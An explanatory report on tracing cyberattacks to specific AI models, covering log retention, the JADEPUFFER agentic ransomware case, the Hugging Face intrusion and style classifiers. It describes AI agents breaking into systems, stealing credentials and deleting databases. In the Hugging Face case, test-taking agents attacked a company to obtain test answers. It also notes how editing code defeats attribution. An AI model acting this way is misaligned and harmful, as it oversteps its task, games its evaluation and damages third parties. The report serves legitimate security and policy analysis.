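# Tracing an attack to a specific AI model, and whether the risk to reputation deters developers

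## What tracing an attack to a model requires, and why reputation depends on it

Model attribution means establishing which AI model someone used in an attack. These are mostly large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They answer questions and write software, and a user can also set one up as an *agent*, which takes actions over many steps, such as running commands on a computer. Attackers want much the same help from them as programmers do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 had used Claude to develop tools for an attack, nearly always malware.

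Anthropic could count these accounts because it runs the service through which they reached its model. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot see activity on that service, and the public sees even less. The *developer* of a model, meaning the company that trains it and whose brand it carries, may therefore be the only party that knows what part the model played, and sometimes even the developer does not know. This matters beyond police work because fear for its brand is one reason a developer might pay for *safeguards*, meaning any measures to prevent, detect or stop harmful use of its model.

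### How people reach a model, and who keeps the record

The most direct evidence is a *prompt log*, a stored record of what a user asked a model and what the model answered or did. Who holds the log, and for how long, depends on how the user accessed the model.

Most people use a chat app, and on Claude's consumer plans they can delete a conversation whenever they like. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company then clears it from its own storage within 30 days. If an automated system has flagged the conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. An attacker's conversation that looked innocent enough to avoid being flagged can therefore be gone within a month of being deleted.

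Businesses and programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends requests to the model. The usual limit for keeping API data is 30 days. Anthropic deletes API requests and answers within that time unless it needs them to enforce its rules or obey the law, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to protect its services or other people. If a victim discovers a break-in after six weeks, the relevant log will usually have been deleted.

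Some API customers have *zero data retention*, which means the developer does not store the content of their requests after answering them. OpenAI grants it case by case and can, with written notice, withdraw it from a customer for a particular model to investigate severe risks. It does not cover people on the ordinary ChatGPT plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

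The two companies spent much of 2026 working out how much of this arrangement they could keep as models became more capable. In June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most powerful models, including for customers whose data had previously not been retained. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together, which is impossible if each request is discarded. When customers use the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the cloud company holds the retained data.

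Large customers objected, and in September Anthropic offered eligible ones an alternative. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the log in its own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems scan it and send any warnings to the customer. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. These arrangements may catch an attack as well as a central log would, but they change where an investigator has to look for the prompts afterwards. Although a bank is unlikely to carry out an attack, an attacker could use a bank's stolen login, and Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials. In that case, the company whose login was stolen would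 hold the prompts.

Coding tools make tracing harder. Anthropic makes one itself, Claude Code, and 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused it. Other tools pass requests to models from several companies. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, every request goes through Cursor's servers, even when users supply their own key to the developer's API. In its privacy mode, Cursor has zero-retention agreements with the developers, although a developer may still store a prompt that triggers its abuse detectors. The code editor Zed has similar agreements for the models it hosts, except where a developer requires retention. When Zed users supply their own keys, the developer's terms apply. A request may therefore leave a record with the toolmaker, the developer, both or neither. Tracing is also uncertain when a request comes through a *reseller*, a service that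 passes its customers' requests to a developer's model, with or without permission. The developer may see the reseller's account but not the customer.

Finally, anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own or rented computers, so its developer has no record of use, and any log that exists is in the attacker's hands. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that Anthropic's figures on banned accounts cover only misuse of its own models, and that the more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other companies to avoid being watched. Counts of misuse based on developers' records therefore probably leave out some of the most capable attackers.

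### Who attacked, and with what

*Actor attribution* means establishing which person, group or state carried out an attack, and it is a much older practice than tracing an attack to an AI model. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, distinguishes the technical analysis of an incident, the legal question of whether it broke international law, and the political decision to announce who did it. Private companies can usually do the technical part, grouping incidents and linking them to known attackers. Only states take on all three parts, and they may know who was responsible but prefer not to say. *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) treats the decision to name an attacker publicly as a separate problem, in which a government has to weigh several considerations against one another.

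Model attribution means identifying what carried out an attack or helped to, as distinct from who was behind it. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and divides the "what" into the model and its *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Success at one kind of attribution implies little about the other. Analysts may be sure that a particular state's hackers were responsible without knowing which model they used, if any. A developer may be certain that the attacker used its model but know the attacker only as an account in a false name, and identifying the model does little to narrow the field of suspects when millions of people use it. AI also makes it harder to identify the attackers, because agents can now imitate the documented habits of known hacking groups, as *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches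 and colleagues, 2026) found in simulated attacks.

How much an investigator can conclude about a model depends on what they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes three levels of access. The model's owner can examine its inner workings and training data, a firm that uses the model in its business has logs and prompts, and an outsider has only the inputs and outputs. In the paper's running example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts to recommend a fraudulent product, and the investigators already know which assistant to examine. The victim of an attack has less to work with than even the paper's outsider. As Pasquini and colleagues point out, a defender sees only the requests that arrive and the commands that run on the target, and cannot query the attacker's model. To learn more, the victim needs the developer's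 help, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure by which developers hand over evidence.

### Five claims that need separate proof

Before an attack can fairly damage a developer's reputation, somebody has to establish five claims, each of which needs different evidence. An invented case shows how some of these claims can be true without the others. Intruders copy a freight company's customer contracts and demand money for them, with help from a model made by Arden, an imaginary developer.

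1. *The attackers used AI.* The freight company's investigators find a script with unusually tidy comments, and a burst of commands too fast for anyone to have typed. Both fit an AI agent. They also fit a careful programmer with an ordinary automated tool, so an honest report can say no more than "possibly". If the attackers had used the model only beforehand, to write the script, no agent would have touched the network at all. Preparation of that kind dominates the data of Guru and colleagues: only 54 of their 832 accounts used the model to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Failure at this point is hard to see from outside, because the case simply goes down as a normal break-in.

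2. *They used this model.* The style of the script would suit Arden's model and two of its rivals. Six weeks later the police seize a laptop that holds saved sessions with Arden's model named in them. That is strong evidence, although a file can carry a wrong name. The obvious check is Arden's own log, but Arden deleted it after 30 days because no system had flagged the account. Where investigators get stuck here, their report will typically mention "a commercial AI tool" and leave it at that.

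3. *The public knows.* The police are keeping the laptop for a trial. The freight company has no wish to advertise the break-in, and Arden, if it has heard, volunteers nothing. At this stage a small circle of people know that Arden's model took part, and Arden's reputation is exactly what it was. Then a newspaper hears about the laptop.

4. *The claim is credible.* The newspaper has one unnamed official as its source, and Arden replies that it cannot confirm the story. Security researchers have a customary answer to doubts of this kind. They publish *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as a server address or a file signature, which others can check against their own systems. A prompt log offers outsiders no such check, since only Arden, the police and the attackers ever had a copy. Readers have to take somebody's word for it.

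5. *The model mattered enough for its developer to take the blame.* The saved sessions reveal that the intruders got in with a password they had bought, and asked the model to tidy their script and translate the ransom note. Arden can fairly answer that a hired programmer and a dictionary would have done as well. What is at issue is *uplift*, how much more harm an attacker could do with the model than without it, and to measure it one has to compare the attack with another that never took place.

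The fifth claim is difficult to establish even for a developer with the full logs. Guru and colleagues gave each banned account a risk score with three parts: the threat the person posed, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Such parts are usually multiplied, but they added them so that working malware with no known victim would still register. As they acknowledge, this means defenders can use the score to judge how much a case should worry them, but not to predict whether an attack will succeed. The score is a sensible way to decide which accounts to look at first, but it can't establish what the same attacker would have managed without the model.

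The claims need not come in this order. A developer that announces an attack from its own records supplies the first three at once, as Anthropic did in November 2025 when it reported an espionage campaign that had used Claude Code. People can also believe a false claim. If the laptop's files had wrongly named Arden's model, Arden's reputation would have suffered for an attack that used a rival's model.

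### The reputational argument, and the objection to it

*Reputational deterrence* is the effect of expected brand damage on a developer's willingness to pay for safeguards. The argument for relying on it is commercial. A developer whose model helped to cause a catastrophe could expect to lose customers who did not want to be associated with it, staff who could find work elsewhere, and the goodwill of the politicians who decide how tightly to regulate it. Safeguards look cheap by comparison, so the developer has reason to pay for them before anything happens. Developers do recognise the danger. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that it would suffer if bad actors did damage with its models, "or if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse", as quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms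 from runaway AI*. It also warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which would leave the company exposed to much of the loss, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* adds that safety is central to Anthropic's brand, so it has more of a reputation for safety to lose than most. However, a company preparing to sell shares has to list its risks, and the list does not show how much it spends on avoiding them.

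The objection is that an attack cannot damage a developer's reputation unless people have reason to suspect its model was used. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards will therefore discount the damage by the chance that all five claims are ever established. The best evidence for the second claim is often held by the company it would hurt. Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a comment from an Indian policy institute on Anthropic's 2025 disclosure, argues that a company that reports misuse risks lowering its valuation, harming its reputation and attracting regulators, "while its silent competitors go unpunished". Keeping the evidence is also risky, because the logs that help a developer catch an attacker can later prove that its model was involved. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected its 30-day rule to be unpopular and to "pose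 real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

Some reputational damage would not depend on tracing an attack to a specific model. Ortutay reported that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry. The public would need to believe only that AI was involved and that its involvement mattered. But the damage would affect careful and careless developers alike, so a developer that spent heavily on safeguards would be protecting its rivals' reputations as well as its own.

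## What victims can learn from the attack itself

In two attacks that became public in July 2026, investigators had an unusually full record of the intruder's commands. They concluded, with good reason, that an AI agent had issued the commands, but they could not identify the model on their own. Nobody has publicly named the model behind the extortion attack known as JADEPUFFER. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, the developer came forward within five days, and its account lets us check what the victim had worked out.

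### JADEPUFFER

Sysdig, a cloud security company, uses the name JADEPUFFER for whoever was behind an attack on an organisation's database. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) described the attack as the first documented case of a language model running a *ransomware* operation from beginning to end. Ransomware locks a victim's data so that the attacker can demand money to restore it. The intruder entered through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and moved on to a separate database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom note and deleted entire databases. It never stored the encryption key, so paying would not have brought the records back.

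Sysdig captured more than 600 pieces of the intruder's code, and the target contained text planted for an intruder to find. Few victims would have either. Clark argues that a language model was in charge, using four kinds of evidence that vary a good deal in strength.

The intruder's code had comments explaining the reason for each step, which databases offered the best return and which was the largest. Language models add such comments by default, but people seldom annotate a command they will run once and throw away, so it is unlikely that a person wrote the code by hand. However, a person could have asked a chatbot for the code and then sent it, and anyone who wanted an attack to look like the work of AI could add such comments. The comments are also an unreliable record of what happened. According to one, a copy of the data was already on another server, but Clark found no evidence that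 anyone had copied it there.

Timing is better evidence that the model was working on its own. At 19:34:24 UTC the intruder created an administrator account, and twelve seconds later it tried to log in and failed. It then tested two possible explanations at once. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and created a new one by a different method. The next login worked. A person could hardly have read the error, found the cause and written the correction in that time. An ordinary attack script is fast enough, but it can only repeat itself or apply a fix that its author foresaw. Clark found several other failures in the same session, each with a correction that fitted its cause, and a programmer is unlikely to have foreseen them all. The timing doesn't rule out a person who set the goal, watched and occasionally stepped in.

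The planted text was meant to reveal whether an intruder could understand it. Clark reported that the intruder responded in a way that made sense only if it had understood the words, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. A conventional scanner, which looks for fixed patterns, would not have responded this way, but a person might have. Clark gives neither the wording of the text nor the response, so outsiders cannot check this part of the argument.

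Planted text and timing are most useful together, because the text helps to distinguish AI from ordinary software and the timing helps to distinguish it from people. *Hunting for AI hackers* describes a project that used both tests. Its researchers set up decoy servers that looked poorly protected, planted instructions that a language model would be likely to follow, and measured how quickly each visitor responded. In an early deployment of about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempted interactions, eight of which looked like possible AI attacks. Most victims have no such decoys and would have to rely on timing alone.

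Clark's remaining evidence, the payment address in the ransom note, is the weakest. Bitcoin's developer documentation uses the same address as an example, so it would have appeared many times in a language model's training data, and the model could have reproduced it from memory. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, and the attacker may have controlled that wallet and given the agent its address. Clark could not decide between these explanations because Sysdig had "no visibility into JADEPUFFER's system prompt or agent configuration", meaning the standing instructions and settings that the attacker had given the agent. If the attacker supplied the address, it is not evidence of AI. If the model reproduced it from memory, probably nobody checked the note before it went out.

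Other security specialists accepted that the attacker had used a model but disputed how much the model had done alone. In Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), Aaron Walton pointed out that a human operator still directed the model, and judged from the missing decryption key and useless payment address that the operator was unskilled. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* also reported that the attack had needed human involvement. Sysdig's record supports their caution because it doesn't show where the agent got the administrator's login details it used to reach the database. The agent may have found them elsewhere, or a person may have supplied them. Since the login gave access to the real target, where it came from considerably affects how much of the attack should be credited to the model.

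Clark did not name the model. Several developers' names appear in the record because the agent searched the Langflow server for keys to the services of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, among others. The agent was looking for keys to steal, so these names do not show which model it ran on. The self-explaining code does not identify the model either, since many models write this way. Researchers have built classifiers that try to identify a model from its writing and coding style, but Clark reported no such test.

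The same operator soon returned to the same Langflow server. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, reported new ransomware designed to destroy AI models and their training data. As before, when one approach failed, the agent wrote and reworked a series of scripts until it had a working alternative, which took five minutes and 24 seconds. Clark again named no model. At the end of August, Clark and a colleague explained on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast how they had recognised the agent and the person directing it. The notes to that episode, *JADEPUFFER* (2026), did not name a model either.

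Sysdig found much better evidence about the operator than about the model. The new ransom note gave the same contact address as the earlier attack, which Clark considered the strongest link between the two. Clark also published indicators of compromise from both attacks. All of this evidence concerns the operator and their tools, and the operator could have switched models between the attacks without changing any of it.

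### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems, and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company judged that the harness around the model seemed to derive from one made for security research, but it wrote only "used LLM still not known" about the model itself.

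Hugging Face could not tell whether the attack used a commercial model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Investigators need to settle this first, because the police could request a developer's records only if the model was commercial.

The size of the log did little to help identify the model. More commands give the investigator a fuller account of what the intruder did, and perhaps more samples of its style, but none includes the name of the model that wrote it. In its later technical timeline, Hugging Face put the total at about 17,600 actions. It reconstructed them from the agent's own logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine that the agent was using as a base, and matched them with the records on its own platform. Even with both sets of logs, Hugging Face could not identify the model.

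Hugging Face also used AI to read this material. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. A victim without the skill to run its own model might have taken much longer to establish that an agent was responsible.

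The signs of an agent were again speed, volume and persistence. The methods did not distinguish it from a human, since Hugging Face thought a capable human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also attributed the novelty to the operator's speed and autonomy. The two agents otherwise behaved differently. JADEPUFFER deleted databases, whereas a Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the agent there requested only a simulation whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service. An agent's conduct depends heavily on its task and instructions, so the same model could power both a cautious intruder and a reckless one.

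On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder had been a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents searched for the answers to the test and targeted Hugging Face as a possible source. No customer was involved, and nobody had hired the models to attack Hugging Face or tricked them into it. Both companies said they had seen no sign of malicious intent.

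The dates below combine Hugging Face's accounts with OpenAI's later technical report and its public updates.

| Date (2026) | Event | What people knew about the model |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 July | Agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs. They compromise its production systems from 11 July. | OpenAI has records of its agents but has not connected them with an attack on Hugging Face. |
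| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. | It suspects an AI agent but does not know the operator or the model. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | OpenAI does not know that its own agents were responsible. |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by agents in its own research systems. | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face. |
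| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen login details, and they compare evidence. | Both companies now have reason to think OpenAI's agents were responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. | The public learns that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model took part. |
| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline, and OpenAI adds details. | OpenAI describes the unreleased model as an internal prototype that it never meant to release. |

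### How the two companies made the match

OpenAI first had evidence of its responsibility on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. According to its technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, and that activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Had the agents not acted against those systems that weekend, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover that it was responsible. Its announcement on 21 July credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which could give the false impression that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face.

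While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found login details for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because an intruder had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, writes that this exchange was when OpenAI realised the two incidents were one.

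Besides the matching login details, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account where OpenAI had found the files. Login details are long and specific, so two unrelated investigations would be very unlikely to turn up the same ones, along with the same server name and storage account. These matches are much stronger evidence than a writing style or a burst of fast commands. Still, each company had only half of the evidence. Hugging Face could show what the intruder had used, but it needed OpenAI to confirm whose agents had used it.

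The server name was probably the best lead in Hugging Face's own evidence, but it was not proof, because intruders often work through other people's computers. These agents worked through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. If Hugging Face had accused that customer because of the traffic from its machine, it would have accused another victim. An OpenAI server name could likewise have meant that someone had broken into OpenAI. Even if the name led to the right company, it would not have identified the model.

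OpenAI's admission also left it unclear which models had carried out the attack. It had named GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on public sale, and mentioned one other, but its president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini that these were only two of "a combination of different models". OpenAI's technical report later put the number at two and attributed most of the attack to the internal prototype. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could estimate each model's share because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. For several weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model involved that the public could name.

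Researchers without the transcripts could not have made such an estimate. *Further public evidence of the OpenAI huggingface attack* examined scripts and files that the agents had left on public parts of Hugging Face's platform. The researchers found a single-minded interest in one test of hacking ability, and scripts with names that openly described their purpose, which they thought more typical of a hacking exercise than of a real attack. They also found two groups of accounts with somewhat different habits, but left open whether these belonged to separate agents or to successive phases of the same attack. Nothing in the public traces justifies matching the two groups with OpenAI's two models.

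The attack was in most respects easy to attribute. The victim was an AI company with the expertise to analyse an agent's behaviour. The developer was also the operator, so there was no anonymous customer to identify and no reseller between it and the user. The developer still had its records, and it cooperated. In an ordinary case of misuse, a developer would have to find one account among millions, possibly after it had deleted the conversations.

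OpenAI was running the test without the safeguards it applies to customers, which it maintains would have flagged the activity as unsafe. It also believes that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI might notice a customer attempting the same thing sooner than it noticed its own agents. That would depend on the attacker using OpenAI's service in a way that OpenAI could monitor, and on somebody acting on the warning. In late June, OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about agents in a related test and seen no need to stop the test.

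### If OpenAI had stayed silent

The public would have known that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face even without OpenAI's announcement, because Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July. The company did not know who was responsible when it did so, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's investigators would probably also have worked out the agent's purpose eventually. The only customer content the agent accessed was a set of solutions to tests of hacking ability, which would suggest that somebody was running a model through those tests. But this would not have shown who was responsible, because universities, security companies and hobbyists run such tests as well as developers.

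Much would then have depended on the server name. Hugging Face, or the police it had reported the intrusion to, could have asked OpenAI what the server had been doing. OpenAI might have confirmed its role in private, or replied that it was investigating a break-in of its own. Hugging Face would have had good reason to be suspicious but no easy way to check the answer. OpenAI would also have had to avoid contacting Hugging Face about the stolen login details, because that contact brought the two investigations together. It had reasons to keep quiet, as California's later lawsuit over the attack suggests, but it would have been relying on Hugging Face never to follow up a lead it already had.

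The model would have been harder to identify than the company. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had ever had access to the prototype that carried out most of the activity, so outsiders had no samples of its output to compare with the agent's code. At most, they could have said that the code resembled that of OpenAI's public models, if it did. GPT-5.6 Sol's part, about 5% of the activity, would have been even harder to identify.

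If a customer had carried out the same attack, the traces would have been less likely to include the name of a developer's server. They would have led to whatever machines the attacker had rented or broken into, as they did with JADEPUFFER. One of the servers in JADEPUFFER's second attack was on Google's cloud service, but that is not evidence that the agent ran on a Google model. A developer that recognised its customer behind such an attack could close the account and say nothing, and the victim would have no evidence that there was more to find out.

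## Identifying a model from the style of its text and code

JADEPUFFER's self-explaining code was good evidence that a language model had written it, but not of which one. Identifying the model is harder in a real investigation than in laboratory tests. Researchers have built *classifiers*, programs that sort samples into categories, which can identify the model behind a piece of prose or code more than 95% of the time. In those tests, the researchers knew that every sample came from one of a few models and that nobody had edited it, whereas an investigator usually knows neither of these things.

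### How a classifier learns a model's habits

To train a classifier, researchers give several models the same prompts, label each answer with the model that wrote it, and adjust the classifier until its predictions match the labels. They then test it on answers it wasn't trained on. Because every model gets the same prompts, the classifier has to tell the models apart by style rather than subject matter.

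In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. With 10,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts from each model, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers put the words of every text in random order, accuracy was still 88.9%, which suggests that much of the evidence is in word choice. For example, ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", and Claude often used "according to" and "based on". When the researchers kept only the layout, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, accuracy was 73.1%.

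Code leaves less room for style than prose does, but models still differ in how they comment, name and organise it. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 4,000 programming tasks, such as sorting a list or connecting to a server, and collected 32,000 programs in C. They trained classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest. The best classifier was 95.4% accurate at distinguishing five models from different developers, and 97.6% accurate at distinguishing GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o. Comments were the strongest clue. Without them, another classifier's accuracy on the five models fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. Comments are also the easiest part of a program to delete or change, since they don't affect what it does.

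Other habits are harder to remove. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 250 tasks ten times each, producing 50,000 JavaScript programs. Their best classifier identified the model with 95.8% accuracy among five GPT models, 94.6% among ten models and 88.5% among all twenty. They also replaced meaningful names in the programs with short, arbitrary ones. In a quicker training run, this reduced accuracy on the twenty models only from 86% to 84%, and removing comments and layout made about as little difference. Models evidently also differ in how they pass data from one part of a program to another. However, the researchers trained a separate classifier on each kind of altered code, whereas an investigator may not know how an attacker has altered the code.

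*Code Fingerprints* (2026) found consistent differences among four models in four programming languages, so the effect isn't limited to C and JavaScript. It is less clear whether the effect extends to malware. The C and JavaScript tasks were ordinary, and a single model wrote each program. But attackers often reuse existing tools, and a model may have written only part of the code that investigators recover.

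Classifiers can also recognise coding agents from the changes they submit to shared software projects. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes one that scored 97.2% on 33,580 submissions from five agents, including Claude Code and Cursor. But *AgenTag* (2026) found that the agents' written descriptions of their changes were almost enough to tell them apart and that the code added little, and an intruder has no reason to write such descriptions. Recognising Cursor also wouldn't identify the model, because Cursor works with models from several developers.

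An investigator without a trained classifier probably can't get a reliable answer by asking a chatbot who wrote the code. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) showed five models one program at a time and asked each whether it was the author. The models scored between 49% and 58%, and guessing would score 50%. When the models had to pick their own program from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one.

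### Missing models, new versions and edited output

All of these classifiers choose from a fixed list of candidates, which researchers call a *closed set*. If the true author is not on the list, the classifier still picks a model that is. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving one model at a time out of the training data. The classifier trained without Grok's writing attributed 82.8% of Grok's text to ChatGPT.

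A classifier that is allowed to answer "none of these" may still choose one of its candidates when it should reject them all. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a system that estimates how likely each candidate would have been to write a given text and can reject them all if none fits. The researchers trained it on GPT, Claude and Gemini, then gave it prose from seven recent models by four Chinese developers. ATLAS rejected at most 0.4% of any model's texts. It attributed 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. One possible reason is that a developer trained its model on another model's output, which can pass on that model's habits, but the resemblance alone does not prove this.

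If the same happens with attackers' messages or code, people could blame the wrong developer. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, to analyse an intrusion into its own systems, and an attacker could run it just as easily. A style test might then wrongly attribute the attack to Claude. Even if Anthropic searched its records and found nothing, a sceptical public might suspect it of deleting or hiding the evidence.

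Classifiers are less accurate on text from new versions of a model, even when the right developer is on the list. Ko and colleagues collected texts from four successive versions of five families of models, trained ATLAS on the oldest version of each, and tested it on the other three. Its accuracy was 99.7% on the versions it was trained on and 84.3% on the newer ones. When the subject and instructions also changed, accuracy fell to 74.3%. ATLAS was still the best of the ten methods they compared. Investigators could retrain a classifier after each public release, but not for an unreleased model such as OpenAI's prototype.

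Editing removes some of the evidence, but seldom all of it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used 799 prompts and one model from each of eight families, so guessing would score 12.5%. Accuracy was 81.4% on the original texts and 71.9% after a language model had paraphrased them. It fell to 55.9% when the researchers also removed formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the opening and closing words. Sun and colleagues reported over 91% on paraphrased text, but they had trained their classifier on paraphrases. Paraphrasing may also lead investigators to the wrong model. Barkhordar and Thapa cite earlier research in which paraphrased text took on the style of the model that paraphrased it.

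Tests on code become much harder when they combine these difficulties. *AICD Bench* (2026), by Orel, Azizov and colleagues, contains two million samples in nine programming languages, including code from 77 models in 11 families. Some of the test samples came from models that were absent from the classifiers' training data. The researchers judged that existing methods performed far below the level needed for practical use.

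A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 13, set a similar problem, in which entrants had to assign code to one of ten model families or to a human. The organisers used macro-F1, which scores each category from 0 to 1 and averages the results. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) reports a score of 0.40 for an entry that came 13th of 34. Guessing would have scored 0.09. Simply counting correct answers would have been misleading, because people had written 88.4% of the samples. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes a first version of a classifier that was right 88.4% of the time but had a macro-F1 of only 0.086, so it was almost useless for telling one model from another.

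The same imbalance produces false alarms. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested whether detectors could identify coding agents' changes to software projects without relying on the signatures the agents left. The detectors were fairly good at ranking agents' changes as more likely to be agent-written than people's, yet at most a third of the changes they flagged came from agents. There was so much human work that even a modest error rate produced more false alarms than correct detections.

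### From a match to a probability

Suppose investigators recover code from an attack. Before examining its style, they estimate a 10% chance that model A wrote it, because A accounts for about a tenth of similar attacks. A classifier then names A. The strength of this evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to name A when A wrote the code than when another model did. If it names A for 80% of A's code and 4% of other models' code, the ratio is 20.

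In 1,000 such cases, A would have written the code in 100 and other models in 900. The classifier would name A correctly in 80 cases and wrongly in 36. When it names A, then, it is right in 80 cases out of 116, or about 69%. Now suppose that the attackers edit their code, so that the classifier names A for only 45% of A's code and for 15% of everyone else's. The ratio is then 3. The classifier would name A correctly in 45 cases and wrongly in 135, and the probability is 25%. The general rule is:

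odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

With a ratio of 20, odds of 1 to 9 become 20 to 9, which is again 69%.

In a civil case in England or the United States, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A reliable figure of 69% would meet that standard, although a court might hesitate to decide a case on statistics alone. It would not meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts put no number on that standard, but a method that is wrong almost one time in three leaves reasonable doubt. A figure of 25% meets neither standard, since it means that A probably did not write the code. It would not justify naming A in a headline, but it could justify asking A's developer to search its records, because A may still be the most likely single candidate if many other models share the remaining 75%.

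The result depends as much on the starting probability as on the classifier. With a likelihood ratio of 20, a starting probability of 2% rises to 29%, and one of 30% rises to 90%. Nobody has a sound basis for choosing between these starting probabilities, because counts of misuse leave out attackers who run open-weight models.

The published accuracies give a rough idea of the ratios that real classifiers achieve. The calculations below start from 10% and assume that each classifier spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong candidates.

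| Test | Accuracy | Approximate likelihood ratio | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues: prose, known versions | 99.7% | 1,400 | 99% |
| Bisztray and colleagues: C programs, five models | 95.4% | 83 | 90% |
| Modarres and colleagues: prose, unedited | 81.4% | 31 | 77% |
| Ko and colleagues: prose, newer versions | 84.3% | 21 | 70% |
| Ko and colleagues: prose, newer versions, new subjects and instructions | 74.3% | 12 | 56% |
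| Modarres and colleagues: prose, paraphrased and stripped | 55.9% | 9 | 50% |

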